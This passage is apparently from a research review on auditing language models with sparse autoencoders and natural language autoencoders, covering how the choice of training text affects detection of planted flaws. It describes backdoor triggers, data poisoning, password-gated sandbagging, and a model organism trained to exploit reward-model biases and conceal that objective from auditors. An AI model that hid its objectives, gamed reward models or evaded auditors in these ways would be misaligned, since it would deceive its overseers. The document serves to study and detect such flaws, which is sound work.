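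Retrieval tolerates an imprecise guess better than red-teaming does, because five seeds on roughly the right subject can bring in millions of tokens of related text. Trying several subjects also takes fairly little compute, since each of the physics experiments took less than 12 hours on four GPUs. When SAE Boost attached its chemistry, Russian and United Nations dictionaries to the same general dictionary, the variance explained on general text fell by less than one percentage point. An auditor could therefore work through a list of suspected domains, though SAE Boost combined only three.

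## Choosing text without naming a danger

With both chat logs and seed examples, the auditor starts by picking a subject. An auditor who suspects nothing in particular needs a method that doesn't require one. One option is to have the model write the text. Another is to run ordinary web text through the model and keep the activations that differ most from one another.

### Text written by the model

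In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried the first option. They gave a model only the special token that marks the start of a text, let it continue from there, and repeated this until they had roughly 100 million tokens. They then trained a dictionary on the model's activations for that text.

The case against outside text is that some of it may be unlike anything the model learned from, or too complex for the model. The activations may then reflect quirks of the text instead of concepts the model uses, but the dictionary will still learn latents to reconstruct those activations. Many developers keep their models' training text secret, so an auditor often can't reuse it, but text the model writes itself should follow roughly the same distribution.

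If this is right, an auditor who oversamples specialist documents that the model barely understands may get latents that describe the documents but reveal little about the model.

Cho and colleagues used two measures to test their idea. The first, the shared-feature ratio, shows how much a dictionary depends on chance. They trained each dictionary twice on the same text, changing only the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting values. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that made the directions as similar as possible overall. The ratio is the share of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

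$$\text{SFR} = \frac{\big|\{\, i : \cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}) \ge 0.7 \,\}\big|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of latents in each dictionary, and $\pi(i)$ is the partner of latent $i$.

The second measure, the fake-feature ratio, is the share of latents that fire on more than 10% of a sample of random tokens. A latent that fires so often on gibberish probably doesn't stand for a concept. But the measure would miss a latent that had learned the footer of a single website, which is the kind of quirk that worried the researchers, because that latent would rarely fire on random tokens.

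The first comparison used Pythia models, which were not trained on instructions, so instruction datasets fall outside their training distribution. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents recurred in the second run when the dictionary was trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% for three instruction datasets. For Pythia 1.4B, 71.5% recurred with the model's own text, 71.4% and 71.3% with two of the instruction datasets, and 61% with the third.

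Web text was harder to beat. The table compares the model's own text with two large public collections, the Pile and FineWeb.

| Model | Latents that recurred: own text | Pile | FineWeb | Fake features: own text | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 0.54% | 0.57% | 0.60% |
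| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 0.19% | 0.29% | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 0.42% | 0.53% | 0.55% |

Dictionaries trained on the model's own text were the least stable for four of the five models. They had the fewest fake features for all five, but not for the two Pythia models. The researchers think Pythia differs because it was trained only on the Pile, so web text closely matches its training data.

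The differences in fake features are also tiny. The Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries had 16,384 latents each, so the percentages correspond to about 68 fake features with the model's own text, 88 with the Pile and 90 with FineWeb. For GPT-2 Small, the counts for its own text and the Pile differ by half a latent, averaged over two runs.

In a more practical test, the researchers trained classifiers on each dictionary's reconstructions. The model's own text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, including for all six models on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Some of these wins were very narrow, one by only 0.01 percentage points.

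Cho and colleagues suspect that web text did well on stability because it is diverse enough to cover what the models know, and that their generated text was too narrow. Gemma 2B wrote 121 million tokens, but only 0.4% of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary appeared at the start of a passage. Generating more text or sampling more randomly might help.

Stability is a poor guide to coverage. A dictionary trained only on weather reports might come out nearly the same every time it is trained and still lack a latent for anything an auditor cares about. Cho and colleagues also left out instruction-tuned models, which most audits examine.

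### Triggers in unprompted text

A model that writes from an empty prompt may never produce the input that triggers a hidden behaviour. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the prompt starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. Unprompted text would help only if it happened to include the phrase.

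To estimate how often that might happen, suppose that a model writes each kind of document as often as it met that kind in training. If $k$ documents out of $T$ tokens of training text contained the trigger, the expected number in a sample of $n$ tokens is

$$E = \frac{k\,n}{T}$$

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supplies realistic values. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens to 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion. For a sample of 100 million tokens from the largest model,

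$$E = \frac{250 \times 10^{8}}{2.6 \times 10^{11}} \approx 0.1$$

The sample has about a 9% chance of containing at least one such document. To expect a hundred of them, an auditor would have to generate about 100 billion tokens. For the smallest model, a sample of the original size would contain about four such documents. An attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the training text is, so this kind of sampling becomes less useful for larger models.

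The assumption behind the calculation can fail in either direction, especially if the trigger came from fine-tuning. In the Harry Potter model that Haselhorst and colleagues built, about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. At that rate, 512 unprompted samples should have included about 26 triggers. Only one sample was about Harry Potter, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the behaviour because the trigger requires gushing enthusiasm.

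Bullwinkel and colleagues got the opposite result. They put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples, and it appeared in 42% to 95% of the text their models produced, depending on the model and the planted behaviour. Their triggers were fixed strings, which are easier to memorise than a tone of voice. They also started each sample from the marker that opens a user's turn, where the trigger had appeared during fine-tuning.

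An auditor of a chat model could therefore generate some of the dictionary's training text from that marker as well as from an empty prompt. If the model has memorised its trigger, this text will contain plenty of examples of it, even if no one has guessed it. But then a scanner like Bullwinkel's may find the trigger without a dictionary.

### Keeping the most varied activations

Selecting for diversity starts with text from outside the model. Ghosh and colleagues streamed FineWeb through three models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and collected the activations in temporary pools. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of each pool (5, 25 or 50 million activations in total), trained dictionaries on what they kept, and compared these with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activations.

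They made the selection either at random or by farthest-point sampling. If $S$ is the set of activations selected so far, farthest-point sampling next adds

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, \text{pool}} \; \min_{s \in S} \|x - s\|$$

In words, it picks the remaining activation that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the selected set.

Suppose a pool has 100 activations, of which 98 lie close together and two lie far from the rest and from each other. A random choice of three has less than a 0.1% chance of including both distant ones. Farthest-point sampling that starts in the cluster picks both in its next two steps. It could therefore make a rare concept much more common in the training data without anyone naming the concept, if the concept's activations lie far from the others.

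Dangerous concepts may not produce unusual activations, because an activation combines many features and a rare one may add only a small component to an otherwise ordinary vector. In practice, the method favoured activations with large values. At the smallest budget, the selected vectors were on average 24% to 34% longer than those in the full stream, depending on the model. Long vectors are unusual in one respect, but nothing suggests that dangerous concepts produce them. The method also can't select an activation that the web text never produced.

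Within each comparison, Ghosh and colleagues used the same model, layer, dictionary size and design, sparsity setting, and other training settings. Differences in the results should therefore come from the amount of data or how they selected it.

Automatic descriptions of latents were usually slightly better with farthest-point sampling than with random selection. On Gemma, their score rose by an average of 0.006 to 0.027, on a scale that runs up to 1. With random selection, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, by a similarly small margin.

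Random selection had a clearer advantage in a test where researchers switch off a few latents to remove a misleading cue, much like the repair of the biography classifier. On Gemma, farthest-point sampling scored 0.04 to 0.09 lower. An auditor might find the latents from varied activations easier to read but less useful for changing what the model does.

The test closest to an auditor's problem measured whether a single latent could pick out a named concept. Neither method did consistently better across the models. On Gemma, random selection did slightly better on average at every budget, though most of the differences could be due to chance. None of the tests counted how many rare concepts had a latent, so the main reason to expect that selecting for diversity would help an audit remains untested.

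The amount of data mattered more for individual latents than for overall quality. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference dictionary's. The researchers paired the latents one-to-one with those of the reference and counted a pair as a match if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. With 5 million activations, 28% of latents matched in a simple type of Gemma dictionary that uses a sparsity penalty, and 2% matched in a newer type. With 50 million, the figures were 47% and 29%.

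Latents that fail this test can have different meanings from their partners. One latent from a 5-million-activation dictionary responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. An auditor who checked only the reconstruction error might decide that 5 million activations were enough, although most of the latents would change with more data. Ghosh and colleagues did not report separately whether varied activations made latents more reproducible.

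### When the random seed decides

Training on more text does not remove the effect of the random seed on which latents a dictionary learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the two large Llama 3 8B dictionaries were trained identically except for the seed, but they shared only 30% of their latents. Two smaller Pythia 160M dictionaries, with about 32,000 latents each, shared only 42% after training on the same 8 billion tokens.

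Many of the remaining latents were easy to interpret. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest available match in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second dictionary might have concluded that the training text contained too few court cases, but both dictionaries were trained on the same text.

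In a set of nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary had no match in the other eight. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to recur, which is a problem for audits because a latent for a rare danger would probably fire rarely. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, so enlarging a dictionary to cover more concepts makes the latents it contains depend more on chance.

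An auditor can test whether a latent is missing by chance by training more dictionaries on the same text. If the latent has a 30% chance of forming in each run, the chance that $m$ independent runs all lack it is $0.7^m$, which is 70% for one run and about 17% for five. If the latent appears in any run, the text was good enough to learn it from. If it never appears, the auditor has a better reason to suspect that the text lacks the concept or that the model has no such feature.

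The same caution applies when a new latent appears after someone changes the text. Some of the narrower latents in Anthropic's bioweapons experiment could have come from a new training run alone, but chance is a less convincing explanation for several new latents on the subject the researchers had just added.

A missing latent may also matter less than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, but most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Many responded to surface patterns such as word fragments.

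The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, though each dictionary divided it differently. The information that a missing latent would have represented may therefore still be present, spread over several other latents, much as refusal was in the base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries from the latents most likely to recur. After a little further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Auditors may be safer keeping the less reliable latents too. Latents that fire often are more likely to pass the filter, so it could remove the only latent for a rare danger.

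### Flaws that broad text can reach

A broad choice of text works best for flaws that show up in ordinary use. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by using their fixed collection of prompts, divided into 518 groups, as inspection text. One of their suspect models deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The group of multiple-choice questions stood out by almost 13 standard deviations, although none of its prompts contained the password. Any broad collection is likely to include such questions, so an auditor could find this flaw without suspecting it beforehand.

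Broad text can also reveal part of a more complicated trigger. Another of their models favoured redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Questions about education policy and messages from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers each stood out by about three standard deviations. Neither group contained the full trigger, but together they pointed towards it.

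Two other models dropped their safeguards when an obscure string appeared at the end of a prompt. The collection didn't contain the string, and the method could not recover it. But the prompts on which these models differed most from a clean model included requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and other crimes, which suggested that someone had tampered with their refusals. This evidence is weaker because the clean model had separate safety training, so the models would probably have differed somewhat on harmful requests anyway.

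All three results come from comparing a suspect model with a clean one, without a dictionary. A dictionary trained on broad text would also need a latent for whatever the model computes on those prompts, and the auditor would have to notice that latent among thousands of others. But the prompts that stand out could be used to retrieve more text on the same subject. This would give an auditor who began with no suspicion a domain to oversample, based on the model's behaviour instead of a guess. Haselhorst and colleagues did not try this, and it would not help with a trigger that has no detectable effect when the model runs on ordinary prompts.

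## The 2025 hidden-objective audit and its replication

An auditor who has a model's training text can train a dictionary on it without first identifying a danger. If part of that text caused a flaw, the dictionary is trained on that part too, even if nobody has read it. Anthropic used a dictionary of this kind in a 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective. When its researchers later rebuilt the model, they used a dictionary that had not been trained on the text that caused the flaw.

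### A model that exploits its reward model

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements to score the chat model's responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. But reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chat model may learn to exploit them.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do this (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). It is a model organism, meaning a model in which researchers plant a flaw to test auditing methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two stages of training. Anthropic first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its small models, on text that included synthetic documents about a made-up University of Oxford study,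 which had supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of responses that tell users to see a doctor. In the second stage, Anthropic used example responses and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

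During the second stage, the model also began to act more often on biases that Anthropic had not trained it to act on, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes this as a sign that the model had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

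Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what Anthropic had planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective using several techniques, including a sparse autoencoder.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were the interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less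 often on other models.

### The documents in the dictionary's training text

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that Marks and colleagues had trained their dictionary on the synthetic documents. So although the teams began without knowing the flaw, their dictionary had already been trained on the text that caused it.

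The Oxford study is fictional, so the dictionary's training text will cover it only if someone includes the documents that describe it. But ordinary text discusses reward models and flattery, so a dictionary trained without those documents could still have latents for related ideas.

Lindsey and colleagues looked more closely at what a dictionary learns from the documents. They trained a 10-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of certain parts of the model instead of rebuilding its activations. Its training text included the fictional documents but no conversations or examples of the biased responses.

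One latent represented the biases described in the Oxford study. On pretraining text, it fired almost only on passages that mentioned the study or its biases. The researchers then formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, and the latent fired on all 100. Without that format, it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerns poems. Five other latents with less clear meanings also fired on many of the conversations and almost none of the plain versions.

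The researchers tested whether these latents affect behaviour by suppressing them:

| Start of the conversation | Biased continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Question about top law schools | Tells the user to call 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| Question about top law schools | Tells the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
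| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | "Chocolate" | most likely answer | replaced by "vegetables" |

Almost any conversation activated the latent, so the auditor did not need to guess the right inspection text. In the medical chatbot example, by contrast, an auditor would first have to find the clinic's name. The difficulty here was getting a clear latent into the dictionary, and the documents solved it.

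Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in the earlier project could find the objective with a dictionary trained on the organism's data, but not with one trained without the documents. They worry that the dictionary may have worked as a complicated "semantic search" for incriminating text. If an auditor collects the passages that most strongly activate a latent from text that includes the documents, those passages will be about the Oxford study, so reading them is much like finding the documents by searching.

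Even so, someone could have built such a dictionary without suspecting reward models. With access to all the text from the model's latest round of training, they could have trained the dictionary on it and so included the documents without reading them.

### Rebuilding the model on Llama 3.3 70B

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a version of the organism that outsiders can study. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on the same synthetic documents.

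For the second stage, the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They took prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and sampled six responses to each. For four of the six, they instructed the model to plan how to exploit the biases. A classifier counted how many relevant biases each response exploited, and the researchers paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They left out five biases by removing examples in which any of them was relevant. After training, the model exploited these five more often too.

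In the third stage, the researchers used DPO to train the model to conceal its objective in conversations that Claude wrote to elicit a confession. Afterwards, the confession rate was near zero, even when the red-teaming agent was given the objective or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

Two less direct methods also failed. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits. With the original organism, the first revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

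The model's habits are visible in its responses. For example, anyone who asks for a recipe may notice that it includes chocolate. But red-teamers could not get the model to state the reason that connects chocolate with voting advice and unnecessary decimal places. A dictionary might help uncover that reason.

In the original training, Marks and colleagues also put a tag before each synthetic document to keep the model from revealing its goal in text generated from an empty prompt. The replication left out the tag. Someone could use the same kind of tag to hide a flaw from an auditor who relies on text generated this way.

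### Latent 30277

The replication used a public dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire. According to *When Are Concealment Features Learned?*, the dictionary has 65,536 latents and covers layer 50 of the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* says it was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset that also produced the better refusal latent for Qwen. Its training data included neither the synthetic documents nor the organism's activations.

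To find latents worth reading, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the prompts from their preference-training data through the organism. They added up each latent's strength on the assistant token, the one that marks the start of the assistant's turn:

$$A_i = \sum_{x \in P} f_i(x_{\text{assistant}})$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts. They then examined the 20 latents with the highest totals, and latent 30277 stood out. In conversations, it fired where the organism put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal points, recommended films, urged users to vote, or turned a contrast into a pair of lists. On the synthetic documents, it fired on mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of the biases.

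The latent's meaning was much less helpful in the original Llama. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, it fired mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning and AI. Sheshadri and colleagues think the AI text may explain why the organism's training linked the latent to reward models.

The way a sparse autoencoder works suggests another possible explanation. A latent fires when its encoder direction $w_i$ lines up well enough with the activation. If training adds a new component $v$ to the activation, the latent's input changes by

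$$w_i \cdot v$$

Although the dictionary has no latent for $v$, a latent that partly lines up with $v$ can start to fire. In that case, latent 30277 would partly reflect the new concept, mixed with the latent's older meanings. The latent in the Haiku study was much cleaner, firing almost only on the relevant passages of pretraining text. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of dictionary, and the Haiku dictionary was about 150 times as large, so the synthetic documents may not explain the whole difference.

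An auditor could probably have produced a similar top 20 without knowing the flaw. The prompts came from a general collection, and the ranking depends on them rather than on the biased responses because the assistant token comes before the reply. Other UltraChat prompts might have worked as well, although the researchers did not report trying any.

It is harder to tell how much the researchers' knowledge helped them choose one latent out of the 20. They had the list of biases and could check it against each place where the latent fired, both in conversations and in the documents. A blind auditor who looked up the latent's meaning in the original Llama would have found chemistry and technology, and might have moved on to another latent. An auditor who read the organism's replies would have had a better chance, because population figures, film recommendations and voting advice are a strange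 combination for one latent. Nobody tested this in a blind audit, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the goal.

The ranking could also be improved by subtracting each latent's total in the ordinary Llama. This would remove many latents that get a high total in any chat model, such as one that fires at the start of every assistant turn. An outsider could do this here because both models are public. *When Are Concealment Features Learned?* examines one latent that was absent in the base model and appeared in the trained organism, so the dictionary can register changes from training.

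Some follow-up work depends more heavily on knowing the hidden objective. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares replies that hide the objective with replies that reveal it. Sorting the replies this way requires knowing what the model could have confessed.

### Using all of a model's training text

If the text that caused a flaw is so helpful, an auditor could try including all the text the model was trained on instead of guessing which parts matter. This is partly realistic for a developer. Anthropic had the documents because it wrote them, and developers normally have the text they used to train their models.

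Outsiders usually don't have a model's training data. OLMo2-1B, which Szablewski and colleagues chose for their main experiments, is an exception because its developers published its full training data and procedure. The Llama organism is another, because Anthropic released the training documents with the model. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar fine-tuned version of Llama may be able to compare it with the ordinary Llama but not know what text it was fine-tuned on. Anyone who planted a flaw would also have a good reason to withhold that text.

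A different problem is that an auditor who has the documents may no longer need the dictionary. In a later audit of the Haiku organism, agents that could search only the pretraining text often queried "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

A dictionary still has one advantage over this kind of search, because a latent can show the auditor what to search for. If an auditor sees the same latent fire in every conversation, its strongest examples lead to the relevant documents, even if the auditor has never thought about reward models. The auditor may not have to train a new dictionary. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses an existing model and its public dictionary to analyse text from other sources. An auditor could use training documents as inspection text in the same way, which would take much less compute than training a new dictionary,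 but the existing dictionary would need a suitable latent.

#### Too much text

A large model learns from far more text than a dictionary normally does. Suppose that a model learned from 10 trillion tokens, and that a developer trains a dictionary on a random 40 billion of them, or 0.4%. If each document about the flaw is 400 tokens long and activates the relevant feature throughout, the sample would contain the following:

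| Documents about the flaw | Share of all tokens | Documents expected in the sample | Compared with the Claude 3 Sonnet threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 times as common as needed |
| 25,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 12 times as common as needed |
| 250 | 1 in 100 million | 1 | about 8 times too rare |

The number of documents in the last row is the same as the number that planted a backdoor in the poisoning experiments, though those training runs were much smaller. The sample would have a 37% chance of containing none of these documents. Using all 10 trillion tokens would include them, but they would be just as rare.

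The developer could instead oversample the latest stages of training, which usually involve much less text. In the Llama replication, the synthetic documents made up a whole stage, so a dictionary trained on that stage would have learned from little else. With this approach, the developer has to guess when the flaw arose rather than what it is. That is much easier because there are only a few stages, but the guess can still be wrong. In the later Haiku audit, agents that also had the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data did worse than those with only the pretraining text. The agents with the extra data assumed the flaw came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

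#### Flaws that no document describes

The Haiku organism learned about its biases from text, but a model can also learn to exploit a reward model by trial and error. If a certain kind of response keeps getting high scores, reinforcement learning makes it more common, even if no text describes the bias.

Real reward models have biases of this kind. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly propose and refine possible biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly prefers responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) measured five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as new biases towards the styles of particular models and the order of answers. A chat model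 trained before researchers discovered such a bias could have learned to exploit it, but its training data could not have included reports of the discovery.

A developer could add the responses from reinforcement learning to the text used to train the dictionary. These responses would contain the habit of redundant spacing, so the dictionary might learn a latent for it. But they would not explain that the habit exists to please a reward model, or connect it to other habits with the same cause. The Haiku organism's synthetic documents made that connection explicitly and repeatedly.

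In the study by Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic had directly trained the model to add chocolate to recipes. Suppressing the bias latents changed the answer, but most of the influence towards "chocolate" came through other routes, including latents for herbs and other ingredients. The researchers concluded that training had built a direct habit alongside the general strategy. A model that learned only from rewards might have many such habits and no clear latent for the strategy.

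Planting a flaw through documents may therefore make an audit easier than it would be for a real flaw. Szablewski and colleagues investigated this by training 61 small organisms with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and tried to make the quirks appear equally often under each. How easily their interpretability tools found a quirk still varied widely with the training method. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers built them into the data of OLMo's original preference training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders but found "little valid signal" and left them out of the main results. They note that the training method also affected how easily auditors could interpret a model in *AuditBench* (2026).

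Side effects of planting a flaw can also distort the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends checking that an organism keeps its general knowledge, chat ability and natural-looking outputs. The only check its survey of earlier work lists for the 2025 hidden-objective paper is how often the target behaviour appeared. Such damage may make an audit easier or harder. Among the small OLMo organisms, those that stayed closer to the original model were easier to read with the logit lens, a method that translates activations directly into words.

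For a flaw caused by reinforcement learning, a developer might learn more by comparing text from early and late in training than by looking for a document that explains the flaw. *Data centric interpretability for LLM based multi agent* tested hypotheses about what changes during training, some from dictionary latents and others from a language model's summaries. The hypotheses scored well in automated tests, but the 25 people who tried them as hints found them difficult to use. Most of the language model's hypotheses, and some of those from latents, made people's answers worse.

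## Auditing the same model without its training documents

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic audited the Haiku organism again, this time keeping the Oxford documents out of their tools' training text. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), gives an auditor a few short paragraphs describing what a single activation represents, instead of a list of latents.

### Putting an activation into words

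An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(x)}\Big[\|x - R(z)\|^2\Big]$$

where $D$ is the training text, $z$ is a description that the verbaliser $V$ writes for activation $x$, and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The first part of a dictionary's loss has the same form.

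The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the real activation. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow more accurate reconstructions.

The loss doesn't require the verbaliser to write readable English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. They therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

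After the warm start, the NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%, and a penalty on drifting too far from the starting point helped keep the text readable.

The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They suggested that Claude look at features such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument, but not motives or deception. They also didn't oversample any dangerous subject. About 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models.

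A verbaliser starts with the model's whole vocabulary, so unlike a dictionary, it doesn't need a separate latent for each concept. But it has to learn to translate activations into that vocabulary in a way that works even for activations unlike those it was trained on.

### The second audit of the Haiku organism

For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. They first tried the NLA on nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe with three ingredients. They read the activation at the assistant token, just before the reply. As training progressed, the explanations generally mentioned reward models and related terms more often, and some named the Oxford study. Mentions also spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers could not explain why.

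They then gave the investigation to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original audit. The agent wrote its own prompts and questioned the organism over many turns. Depending on the run, it could also use the NLA, the sparse autoencoder, a search of the organism's training data, or some combination of these. It had to report the root cause of the organism's behaviour and as many of the resulting habits as it could find.

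Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To succeed, a report had to use the training data or the organism's activations to show that the organism had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models. Listing odd habits was not enough. The researchers added credit for evidence from activations because an earlier version of the grader gave it too little weight. They adjusted the grading rules until the grades matched their own judgements of 22 reports.

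The table combines their findings with the success rates in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work.

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% success | 12% to 15% success |
| Pretraining text, including the Oxford documents | Did well by searching | No benefit |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data | Did worse than with pretraining text alone | More successful |

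The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It gave the agent latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent prompted the organism to show one of its habits and then ran the NLA over the reply. The NLA's explanations, most often those at the assistant token, described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already seen to the reason behind it, and did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

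An agent with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. Ten independent runs, each with a 12% chance of success, would have about a 72% chance ($1 - 0.88^{10}$) of producing at least one success. But in a real investigation, most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the auditor would have no grader who knew which, if any, were right.

### What the audit still took from earlier work

The NLA's training text did not include the Oxford documents, but the organism had learned from them, and both halves of the NLA began as copies of the organism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out this knowledge. The verbaliser may therefore have decoded the Oxford study from an activation, or decoded something vaguer and filled in the rest from its own weights. The auditor could find the flaw in either case, but would need to know which had happened to show what the organism was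 computing at that moment.

Starting from the suspect model is also realistic because any developer or anyone who downloads an open model can do it, though an outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model can't.

The choice of layer depended more directly on knowing the answer. The researchers trained both tools just before the model's midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had found the latent for reward-model biases there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The researchers used that later depth for the NLAs in their general tests, so an auditor who did the same would probably have seen the biases but missed their connection to reward models.

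An auditor could train NLAs at several layers, but each one takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### English questions and Russian answers

Anthropic had already used the method on a flaw that nobody had planted. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian, Arabic and Spanish. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

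The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't needed to trigger the switch. The explanations referred to Russian several words before "vodka" appeared, and one described the message as "broken English, likely translated from Russian". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

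This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the data and found examples of this mistake.

The explanations could help even if no training document described the flaw. The researchers learned from them what kind of faulty example to look for, which would have been hard to guess from the Russian reply alone.

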